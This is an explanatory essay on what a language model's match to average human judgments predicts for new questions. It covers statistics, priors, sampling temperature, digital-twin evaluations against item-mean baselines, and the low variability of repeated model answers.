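# What a language model's match to average human judgments predicts about new cases

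## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Psychologists and computer scientists now regularly ask these programs the same questions they ask people, and compare the program's answer with the average human answer. The two are often close. How much can we infer from that closeness about a question that neither people nor the program have been asked yet?

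Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, report a clean example of such closeness. They took 30 one-sentence descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier studies and had people in the United States rate each one from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their sample numbered 374, and about half of it rated these 30 sentences. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate the same sentences ten times over, after showing it some examples with ratings. Six of the results:

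| What "Person X" did | People: average | People: standard deviation | Model: average | Model: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for the owner of an expensive briefcase | 3.36 | 1.02 | 3.64 | 0.20 |
| Gave his coat to someone in the cold | 3.09 | 1.21 | 3.04 | 2.47 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 2.19 | 3.86 | 0.11 |
| Whipped a pony for breaking out of its pen | −1.96 | 2.04 | −3.58 | 0.21 |
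| Shut the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | 1.78 | −3.47 | 0.19 |
| Executed surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | 2.37 | −4.00 | 0.00 |

Each row is an *item*, meaning one question, scenario or stimulus that both people and a model answer. The *item mean* is the average human answer to an item. Across the 30 items, the model's averages rise and fall with the item means almost perfectly. The model also gave nearly the same answer on every run for 29 of the items, while people disagreed about all 30. The exception is the coat, apparently because one run went wrong, since nine runs near +3.8 and one at −4 would produce its figures.

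Suppose a company uses this model to answer questions from the public, and someone asks about an action that appears in no study, such as Person X switching off a neighbour's barking robot dog. What will the model answer, and will people agree with it?

### Averages, spread and correlation

The *standard deviation* measures how far answers typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. If four people rate the elevator item −4, −4, −2 and +2, the average is −2 and the squared distances are 4, 4, 0 and 16. Those average 6, so the standard deviation is the square root of 6, about 2.4. Ten identical answers have a standard deviation of zero.

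The standard deviation measures how much people disagree, but it doesn't show whether they fall into separate groups. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 108 participants in China and 24 configurations of language models divide 100 points of ownership among rival claimants in 42 disputes. In a dispute over a tent that one partner had bought and both had shared, one group of participants clustered around 51 points for the buyer and another around 100, while the models settled on 70. Two groups like these can have the same standard deviation as judgments spread widely around a single peak.

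*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no straight-line relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. For the 30 moral items, the correlation between the model's averages and the item means was .99. Stretching one set of numbers doesn't change the correlation, so a model that doubled every human average would still score 1. The correlation can therefore be .99 even though the model's average in the last row of the table is a point and a half harsher than the human one.

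Researchers often report the square of the correlation, R², and on that measure the moral items are an unusually favourable case. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 commonsense reasoning experiments. On the text-only experiments, the best model reached an average R² of .59, compared with .93 for people, estimated by comparing random halves of the participants. Newer models' answers also vary less than people's. Among the models whose repeated answers Wu and colleagues examined, Claude Opus showed 10% of the human variability and GPT-5.2, the most varied, showed 72%.

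Most comparisons of this kind use the average person as the standard. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) traces this habit to experimental psychology, which often treats differences between people as noise. A second tradition, individual differences research, studies those differences.

### Priors and inductive bias

A *prior* is what a learner expects before seeing the data at hand, written as a probability for each hypothesis the learner entertains. Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated probability once data arrive. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

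P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ P(*d*)

where P(*h*) is the prior, P(*d* | *h*) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*d*) is the sum of P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) over all the hypotheses.

Two newcomers to a town wonder whether the morning bus route is a good one, late on 20% of days, or a bad one, late on 80%. Ana starts out 90% sure that the route is good, and Ben starts at 50%. On the first morning the bus is late. For Ana, the probability of a good route and a late bus was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of a bad route and a late bus was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Her probability that the route is bad therefore becomes 0.08 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 31%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben. Ana now puts the chance of a late bus the next morning at 38%, and Ben puts it at 68%. They saw the same bus and used the same rule, so their predictions differ only because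 of their priors.

Sometimes competing hypotheses fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. A child who learns that it is wrong to trap stray cats might conclude that killing animals is wrong, or only that killing the kinds of animal people keep as pets is wrong. Whether the child later objects to a rat trap depends on which rule the child favoured beforehand. Whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data is its *inductive bias*. A prior is one way to describe an inductive bias. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, training text and training procedure. The network holds no list of hypotheses with probabilities, so a researcher who speaks of its prior is summarizing how it tends to generalize.

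### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A token in Anthropic's Claude models averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. During *pretraining* the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Further training, much of it based on people's rankings of sample answers, then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

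When a user sends a *prompt*, the text the model is to respond to, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Schröder and colleagues compare each draw to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which likelier words occupy more sides.

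*Sampling temperature* makes the draw more or less random. As Real Python, a programming tutorial site, explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the rating −4 a probability of 99% and the rating −3 the remaining 1% (treating each rating as one token). The odds are 99 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which brings them to about 10 to 1, or 91% against 9%. The standard deviation of the model's answers rises from 0.10 to 0.29, still below the 1.0 to 2.4 for people's answers to the six items in the table. The model will not answer +2 at any temperature, because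 it gave +2 no probability at temperature 1.

Users cannot always set the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the setting as removed from the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface, and recommends steering the model through the wording of the prompt. Anthropic also warns that the same input can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero.

Repeating a prompt therefore yields *run-to-run variation*, the differences between one model's answers to the same question. *Between-person variation* is the lasting differences in how people answer. A person's rating of the elevator item combines the average view, that person's lasting difference from it, and passing noise such as mood or a careless click. If the lasting differences had a standard deviation of 1.6 and the noise one of 0.8, their squares would add up to 3.2, and a survey would show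 a standard deviation of about 1.8, roughly the figure in the table. This split is invented, and measuring the real one would require asking the same people twice. Repeated runs of one model under one prompt produce only the noise.

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had 108 people rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of a person described in a sentence such as "Mike can bake a cake", with the word *even* or *only* added. They also ran each sentence 20 times through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1, in each of four layouts of the rating scale. People gave the *only* sentences an average of 4.31, while the model gave them a 5 in all 2,400 answers. On a subset of the sentences, the model's answers also stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that sampling one model many times is no substitute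 for sampling many people.

The result is less extreme for word associations, where no answer is wrong. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared 100 people with 100 repetitions of each of three models. People gave an average of 38.4 different first associations to a cue word, while the models gave 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. The least varied model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, behaved much like a single agent that always gives the most common human replies.

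### Why the question matters for AI that imitates people

Some proposals for safe AI depend on the AI being humanlike. In February 2023 the AI company Conjecture set out a research programme, in *Cognitive Emulation*, for systems that reason the way people do. It aimed to build "predictably boundable systems", which it considered a far simpler goal than a fully aligned artificial general intelligence. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, have since argued in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that today's assistants are already humanlike in a relevant way. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about AI psychology in human terms, but leave open how much the account explains.

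The hope is that a system that answers as people do on familiar inputs will also do so on unfamiliar ones. This would be useful because nobody can test a system on every input it will meet. People face the same problem with one another, but they can usually guess how someone else will take an instruction. A householder who tells a new cleaner to get everything off the floor doesn't expect the cleaner to get rid of the cat. The literal instruction would allow it, but the two share expectations that rule it out and that neither has ever had to write down. If a machine had those expectations too, ordinary guesses about people would also apply to it, including in situations that no tester had thought of.

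The question also arises in practice, because some researchers and firms use models in place of survey respondents or product testers. These models are useful mainly for questions that people have not yet answered.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from a good match to a prediction about a new case runs as follows.

1. **The model matches people on tested items.** Its average answer to each item is close to the item mean. (It might also reproduce the spread of human answers, or predict how a particular person departs from the average, but this premise requires neither.)
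2. **The tests reveal the model's prior.** The match reflects what the model expects before it sees the data at hand. Some researchers try to measure those expectations more directly, for instance by iterated learning, in which each answer generates the data for the next trial.
3. **The average human prior is a prior that people have.** Researchers estimate it by pooling the answers of many people, and the pooled result also describes the individuals who gave them.
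4. **A shared prior gives shared answers on new cases.** If Ben had started out 90% sure of the route, as Ana did, he too would have put the chance of a late bus at 38%.
5. **What holds for a population of answers holds for one deployed system.** A regularity found across many people, many items or many runs carries over to the single answer that one system gives to one user.

The conclusion is that the deployed model will answer the question about the robot dog as people would. This could mean only that its answer will be close to the average of the answers people would give, or, more strongly, that a good many people would give the same answer. In the dispute over the tent, participants clustered around 51 or 100 points for the buyer. An answer of 70 lies between the two clusters and so may well be near the average, but it differs from the answers those participants gave.

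## Three ways a model can match people

The argument's first premise concerns only averages. A model could match people more closely than that, but testing whether it does requires predictions about particular people. Researchers get these by putting a *persona*, a description of a person, in the prompt so that the model answers as that person. They call the simulated respondent a *digital twin* when the description consists of one real person's interview or earlier survey answers.

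Call a person's answer to an item *x* and the item mean *m*. The answer equals *m* plus a *deviation*, *x* − *m*, which is positive for anyone who answers higher than average. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this split to separate three standards:

- *Mean match*: the model's average answer to each item is close to *m*.
- *Distribution match*: the model's answers to each item have the same spread and shape as the human answers.
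- *Individual match*: the model's answer for each person departs from *m* in the same direction, and by the same amount, as that person's own answer.

Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would enjoy a week of camping. They answer 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80, and each person's twin gives the same answer as the person. If we then shuffle the twins' answers at random, the average is still 50 and the five numbers are the same, so the mean and the distribution still match. The individual match is lost, because the person who answered 20 may now have a twin that answers 80. We therefore can't use a statistic that stays the same under this shuffling to judge whether a model can distinguish one person from another.

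Few researchers have checked whether models match individual people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers whose authors favoured using models in place of people. In 35, the authors checked only averages, and in 11 they checked distributions. In the other six, they compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, but they used a scoring method that gives high scores even to a model with no individual match.

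### Why an average answer scores well

Suppose a model gives the same answer *c* for everyone. For a person who answered *x*, the error *x* − *c* equals (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *c*). Squaring it gives

(*x* − *c*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *c*) + (*m* − *c*)²

Now average over all the people. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The first term becomes the square of the standard deviation, *s*². This leaves

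average squared error = *s*² + (*c* − *m*)²

The *s*² comes from disagreement among people, and no choice of *c* can reduce it. The rest is the error added when *c* differs from the item mean.

In the camping example the deviations are −30, −20, 0, 20 and 30, and their squares average 520. A model that always answers 50 therefore scores 520, and one that always answers 60 scores 620. What about the shuffled twins? Each person is equally likely to receive any of the five answers, and an answer *c* costs 520 + (*c* − 50)² on average. Averaging that over the five answers gives 520 + 520, or 1,040. The shuffled twins match the human distribution perfectly and have twice the error of a model that gives everyone the same number. (If nobody could receive their own answer back, the figure would be 1,300. In a large sample the difference vanishes.)

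So a model that answers with the average is closer to a randomly chosen person than another randomly chosen person is. In a large sample, a model's average squared error stays below that of a random person as long as its answer *c* is within one standard deviation of the average *m*. GPT-4o-mini is well within that range even on the execution of surrendering troops, where it was a point and a half harsher than the average person. Its average squared error there is 7.9, compared with 11.2 for a second person drawn from the same population.

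Real twins lie somewhere between a constant and a perfect copy. Their answers vary from person to person and correlate weakly with the people's own answers. If the twins' answers have the right average, a standard deviation of *t*, and a correlation of *r* with the human answers, the same algebra gives

average squared error = *s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*

The best-known test of digital twins found a correlation of about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, twins with the full human spread (*t* = *s*) have an error of 1.6 *s*², compared with *s*² for the constant answer. The error is lowest, at 0.96 *s*², when the twins' spread is a fifth of the human spread. When their spread exceeds two fifths of the human spread, the twins do worse than the constant answer. A researcher who picks the simulation with the smallest error will therefore tend to pick one whose answers barely vary, unless the simulation is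 very good at telling people apart.

Published accuracy scores usually use absolute rather than squared errors. The researcher takes the average distance between prediction and answer, divides it by the length of the scale, and subtracts the result from 1. By this measure, always answering 50 is 80% accurate in the camping example, and the shuffled twins are 74.4% accurate on average. The best constant under this score is the median, the middle answer, which here is also 50. Neither predictor contains any information about who likes camping, even though both percentages sound respectable.

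### Testing models against the item mean

Ahn and colleagues applied this reasoning to four public datasets, each time scoring a simulation that other researchers had built. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on topics including demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The survey's fourth and final wave repeated 88 of the questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They put the same questions to digital twins built from each person's earlier answers.

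The third dataset, SocSci210, comes from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It holds 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Kolluri and colleagues trained models called Socrates on most of them. The fourth dataset is the 2016 round of the American National Election Studies (ANES). An earlier team had simulated its respondents with GPT-3.

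In the Megastudy, the model's average answers correlated at .774 with the human means across the 133 items that Ahn and colleagues could place on a common scale. This is a fairly good mean match, though well short of the .99 for the 30 moral sentences. The distribution match was poor. For a typical item, the standard deviation of the twins' answers was 63% of the human standard deviation in the Megastudy, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210. Only the four ANES items came close to the human spread, at 99%. These figures measure variation across hundreds of different personas, not across repeated runs of the model.

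Ahn and colleagues included a comparison without a persona, which they call the item-mean baseline. It predicts that each participant will give the average of other participants' answers to the same item.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item-mean baseline | Share of deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
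| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs somewhat between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row. The baseline has the highest accuracy in every row. In the Megastudy, the model had each participant's answers to about 500 questions, yet it scored about a point below the baseline, whose prediction is practically the same for everyone.

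The last column measures only the individual match. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each item's human mean from every human answer and every prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. A model that predicted the item mean for everyone would explain none of the variance in the human deviations, however accurate its predictions were. The simulations explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of it.

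These small percentages aren't due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the Megastudy predictions among participants in the same study, as in the shuffling test, the share explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 attempts. The personas do help match the model's answers to the right people, but only slightly.

The baseline has an advantage over the model because it uses human answers to the very question being predicted. Ahn and colleagues mention another team that left such baselines out of its own evaluation for this reason. The baseline is also less useful for new cases, since nobody can compute an item mean for a question that nobody has answered, such as the one about the robot dog. But the comparison still undermines the usual reading of accuracy scores. If a predictor that ignores who is answering can reach 76.9, a twin's score of 75.8 is no evidence that it captures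 anything about its person.

### How much of a person there is to predict

Part of every deviation is temporary noise, which no model could predict. If nearly all of the deviation were noise, explaining 5% of it would be an excellent result.

Toubia and colleagues had asked the same people some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable and 38.8% is noise. The stable share is a test-retest ceiling, the most that any predictor could explain if noise is unpredictable. The twins explain 5.3% of the variance, or about 9% of that ceiling. People's own earlier answers are a more practical comparison. Deviations on the two occasions had a correlation of .612, so the earlier deviation explains about 37% of the variance in the later one (.612 squared), about seven times as much as the twin does.

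The stable part has two components. Some people give higher ratings than others to almost everything, and Ahn and colleagues call this tendency the *person signal*. The *person-by-item signal* is whatever else is stable about a person's answer to a particular question. For example, a man who is lukewarm about most leisure activities may love camping. In Twin-2K-500, the person-by-item signal makes up 54.8 of the stable part's 61.2 percentage points, and the person signal makes up only 6.4.

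The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while participants' own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. On ten questions about support for policies, the signal the model recovered was 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, it was only 0.4 points, although the stable signal was nearly as large there. A record that includes someone's party and ideology helps predict their view of a policy, but it may contain nothing that helps predict their answer to a puzzle about lotteries.

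Ahn and colleagues leave open whether the records lacked the information or the model failed to use it, but one of their results suggests that the model left some information unused. They fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records, and it explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the model's share. The regression had an advantage, though, because it learned how the records relate to each question from other participants' answers to that question. A new question would have no such answers to learn from.

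In the Megastudy, adding detail to the persona raised the share explained from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic facts alone and 4.4% with the full record. Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't raise it further.

### What training on human answers changes

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. Peng and colleagues tried to improve the match by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier survey answers. Ahn and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original on all three kinds of match.

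After fine-tuning, the spread of answers to a typical Megastudy item rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations. The mean match also got worse. The correlation with the item means dropped from .77 to .59, and the average gap between the model's mean and the human mean grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Checking only whether the simulated sample was as varied as a real one would have missed both declines. A second fine-tuned model, which Toubia and colleagues had trained on 500 of their participants, recovered 0.5 points of person-by-item signal, compared with 5.7 for its untuned version.

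Progress on one of the three kinds of match therefore doesn't bring a model closer to the next. Fine-tuning made the answers more varied but didn't match them to the right people, which is roughly the problem with the shuffled twins in the camping example.

Kolluri and colleagues trained Socrates on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments and held out the other 40. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on the training studies but only 0.7% on the held-out studies. The correlation for its mean match also fell, from .905 to .496. A second version, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, explained 3.7% of the variance in deviations on the training studies and 1.8% on the held-out studies. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.5% and 1.8%. The improvement in individual match from training was therefore mostly limited to the training studies.

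Kolluri and colleagues nevertheless report a gain on new studies. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. On held-out studies, the larger Socrates model's distributions were 26% closer to the human ones than its base model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. An improvement in distributions can therefore carry over to new studies even when an improvement in the individual match does not.

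### How 85% and 0.2 can both be right

Two widely cited results seem to contradict each other. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. They reported that the simulated people matched the real people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the real people reproduced their own answers. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of simulated twins in the Megastudy had an average correlation of .197 with those of their human counterparts, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

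The 85% is the ratio of two agreement rates. Across 177 questions, the simulation picked the same option as its person 68.85% of the time, well above the 27% expected from random choice. Two weeks later, the participants picked the same option as before 81.25% of the time, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.85. But a model that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a ratio of 0.71. The interview accounts for the 14-point difference, and much of the rest could come from questions that most people answer alike. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Ahn and colleagues cite Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) for the observation that a model with no persona gets many items right because it predicts the most common answer.

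Toubia and colleagues reported a similar ratio, 88%, for Twin-2K-500, and Ahn and colleagues were able to rerun that evaluation with the baseline included. In their reconstruction, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while the item mean reached 92.6%.

Correlations can mislead in the same way, depending on what is correlated. Suppose Ana rates dental visits 20, supermarket shopping 45 and beach holidays 95, and Ben rates them 0, 55 and 85. The item means are 10, 50 and 90. If a model predicts those means for both people, the correlation across the three questions is .98 for Ana and .99 for Ben, because both prefer the beach to the dentist. But a correlation across people uses one question at a time. The prediction for dental visits is 10 for both Ana and Ben, so it can't correlate with their ratings. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two kinds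 of correlation separately for this reason. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues computed theirs across questions, whereas the .197 is an average of correlations across people.

The Megastudy by Peng and colleagues shows that a model's accuracy can look encouraging yet barely rise when the model gets much better at telling people apart. Full twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for demographic facts alone, 73.4% for an empty persona, and 62.9% for random answers. Hundreds of answers from each participant added only 1.4 points over a prompt that contained nothing about the person. On one outcome, people's sense of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from .105 to .555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

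So the two results are compatible, and they don't rule out simulating individuals. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those behind the Megastudy results, and used several of Peng and colleagues' tests. (Three of the study's authors have meanwhile founded a company that develops such simulations.) When the prompt contained only demographic facts, the simulation agreed with a persona-free simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the prompt contained the interview and the person's other survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%. The participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

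They also compared the simulations with the sample mean. On five personality traits, each scored from 1 to 5, predicting the mean for everyone gave an average error of 0.65. The richest simulation's error was 0.47, so it partly matched individuals, though participants' own retest answers were closer, with an error of 0.30. On economic games in which participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate, the simulations did about as well as the mean. Their errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean's was 0.28. The pattern resembles the one in Twin-2K-500. A simulation does better than the mean when its prompt contains related answers, such as a person's other personality scores, but not when the task is of a different kind.

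### When the average is enough

Many uses don't require an individual match. A firm that wants to know which of two slogans people like better doesn't need the model to predict which customers dislike both. Ahn and colleagues accept that a study estimating a population average needs only a mean match. Kolluri and colleagues argue that for experiments the distribution matters more than individual accuracy, because every statistic researchers compute from an experiment depends on how answers are distributed under each condition.

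This reply is sound, but it depends on how closely the model matches the human mean. In the Megastudy, the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which is about 0.12 when squared. A random sample of *n* people estimates a mean with an average squared error of *s*² ÷ *n*, where *s* is the standard deviation, so Peng and colleagues equate the twins' average with the average of about ten people. Eight is closer, and even that is generous, because squaring the average miss understates the average squared miss. A poll of eight people might help a firm choose between slogans, but it is too small to publish as a measure of public opinion. Adding more twins wouldn't help, since the error doesn't come from having too few of them.

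Some errors are far larger than typical. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of the participants refused, compared with 4% of their twins. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal.

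Models match people more closely when they are given better information about them. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the typical error on General Social Survey items was 0.31 standard deviations when the model had demographic facts and 0.16 when it had interviews and survey answers. By the same generous calculation, an error of 0.16 is about what a sample of 40 people would give. The researchers had to interview a thousand people first to get this result.

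Twins can also supplement a human survey instead of replacing it, with their answers used to correct for chance in who took part. This use depends on how well the twins match individual people, even though the goal is an average. If the twins' answers have a correlation of *r* with people's own, the correction can remove at most a share *r*² of the variance in the estimate. With a correlation of .2 that is 4%, so a survey of 1,000 people becomes about as precise as one of 1,040. Ahn and colleagues report a median correlation of .028 in their data, which would save fewer than one participant in a thousand. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, recommend checking aggregate effects and respondent-level signal separately before relying on such a method.

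The argument about the robot dog needs only a match to the mean, as long as it is used to predict only that the model's answer will be close to the human average. For tested items, a correlation of .774 and a typical gap of 8.6 points out of 100 roughly indicate how well the evidence supports the argument's first premise. Whether many people would give the model's answer also depends on how human answers are distributed. In the camping example, a model that answers 50 matches the mean exactly but agrees with one person in five.

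## Why repeated answers from one model vary so little

Digital twins differ from one another because each prompt describes a different person. When the prompt stays the same, a model's answers can differ only because of random token sampling, and often they hardly differ.

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, would show the original effects from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on thousands of people. They ran each study about a thousand times at temperature 1, planning to treat the runs as participants. They could analyse eight of the studies this way, and three of the eight original effects appeared, compared with four among the people in Many Labs 2. They couldn't analyse the other six as planned because nearly every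 run gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on.

### The "correct answer" effect

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions of taste, politics and morality almost as uniformly as people would answer 2 + 2. They counted an answer as "correct" in this sense if at least 99% of runs gave it. They then repeated the questions with the answer options in reverse order. Some of the results:

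| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Thinks it permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| Would go to a distant shop for a discount on the more expensive of two items | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
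| Gives a company chairman the highest praise for a helpful side effect | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| Identifies as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |

The answer a model repeats is sometimes one that few people give. For example, fewer than a third of people would make the trip to the distant shop, and hardly anyone gave the chairman the highest praise.

When a model's answers vary little, their average can also fail to match the human average, depending on the answer format. A model that gives the same answer every time can still match the human average on a fine-grained scale, but with two options it can't come close unless people are nearly unanimous. If 51% of people choose the kiss, such a model is off by at least 49 percentage points. The first premise of the argument about the robot dog is therefore much easier to satisfy with ratings than with choices.

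A narrow spread also distorts comparisons between conditions. In one of the eight analysable studies, people judged an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat. Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's *d* was 0.78 for the people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for GPT-3.5. A tiny standard deviation makes *d* very large even when the gap between averages is ordinary.

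GPT-3.5's answers varied on some questions. When it was asked for a long-term goal, its answers in different runs included fluency in Spanish, freelance software development and financial freedom. In 36% of runs, it answered that diverting the trolley was permissible in a version of the trolley problem where someone does that instead of pushing a man. So its uniform answers to other questions were not caused by a technical fault that made every run identical.

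Park, Schoenegger and Zhu concluded that models should not be a general replacement for human participants. They also worried that diversity of thought might shrink if AI systems did much of society's work. Their experiment supports the conclusion better than it supports the worry. Comparing a thousand runs with thousands of people makes sense only if each run is like a different person. If we could ask one woman about the trolley a thousand times, erasing her memory after each answer, she would probably be about as uniform as GPT-3.5. The experiment shows that repeated runs of one model don't vary as a group of people does. Testing whether AI systems as a group hold a narrower range of views than people do would require comparing many models.

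The researchers tried to make the runs more like different people by giving the model random combinations of age, race, religion and education in 982 further runs. In every one, the model still said it was impermissible to push the man.

Some of these answers may not have been views at all, because they changed when the options were reversed. On the political question, GPT-3.5 chose whichever option came last in nearly every run. If the order were randomized, as in a careful survey, its answers would split evenly between strong conservative and strong liberal. That spread would be far wider than among people, and all of it would come from the order of the options.

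### Measurements from 2026

Repeated answers from models newer than GPT-3.5 also vary less than people's answers do, though how much less depends heavily on the model. In CogGym, where Wu and colleagues ran each trial ten times, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Google's smaller Gemma 4 14%, and Claude Opus 10%. The four models differ much less in how well they match human averages, with R² ranging from .45 to .59 on text experiments. Claude Opus, whose answers vary least, has the second-highest R². How well a model matches human averages is therefore a poor guide to how much its answers will vary.

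When Wu and colleagues increased the number of Gemma 4 runs from 5 to 50, the model's average R² stayed at .48 or .49.

The study of ownership disputes combined variation between models with variation within each one. Xiao and colleagues pooled five answers per dispute from each of 24 model configurations, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They then reduced the human answers to 18 main dimensions, which capture 80% of the variance among people. On those dimensions, the variance of the pooled model answers was 32.6% of the human variance, or about 57% in terms of standard deviations.

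That 32.6% includes the differences between models from different companies, so it is more than the run-to-run variation of a single model. Answers from two different configurations were on average about 1.8 times as far apart as two answers from the same one. Variance grows with the square of distance, so repeated answers from one configuration would have very roughly a tenth of the human variance.

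Within a single answer, though, models divided the 100 points of ownership more evenly among the claimants than people did. Xiao and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one claimant gets everything and 1 when all get equal shares. The average was 0.788 for models and 0.506 for people.

A model's answers can have higher entropy than people's and still vary less, because each answer can be a compromise where people disagree. Suppose a couple separates, and two friends each divide 100 points between the woman and the man to show who they think owns the piano. One friend gives all 100 to her and the other gives all 100 to him, so the average is 50 points each. A model that answers 50–50 both times has the same average. The friends' answers each have an entropy of 0 and are far apart, while the model's each have an entropy of 1 and are identical.

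Models also disagree with one another over different cases than people do. People formed distinct groups in 14 of the disputes, and the models did in five others. In one scenario, someone digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, a wave washes it away before she can pick it up, and another person finds it. People generally agreed that it belonged entirely to the second finder, but one group of models gave the second finder about 40 points and another gave about 70.

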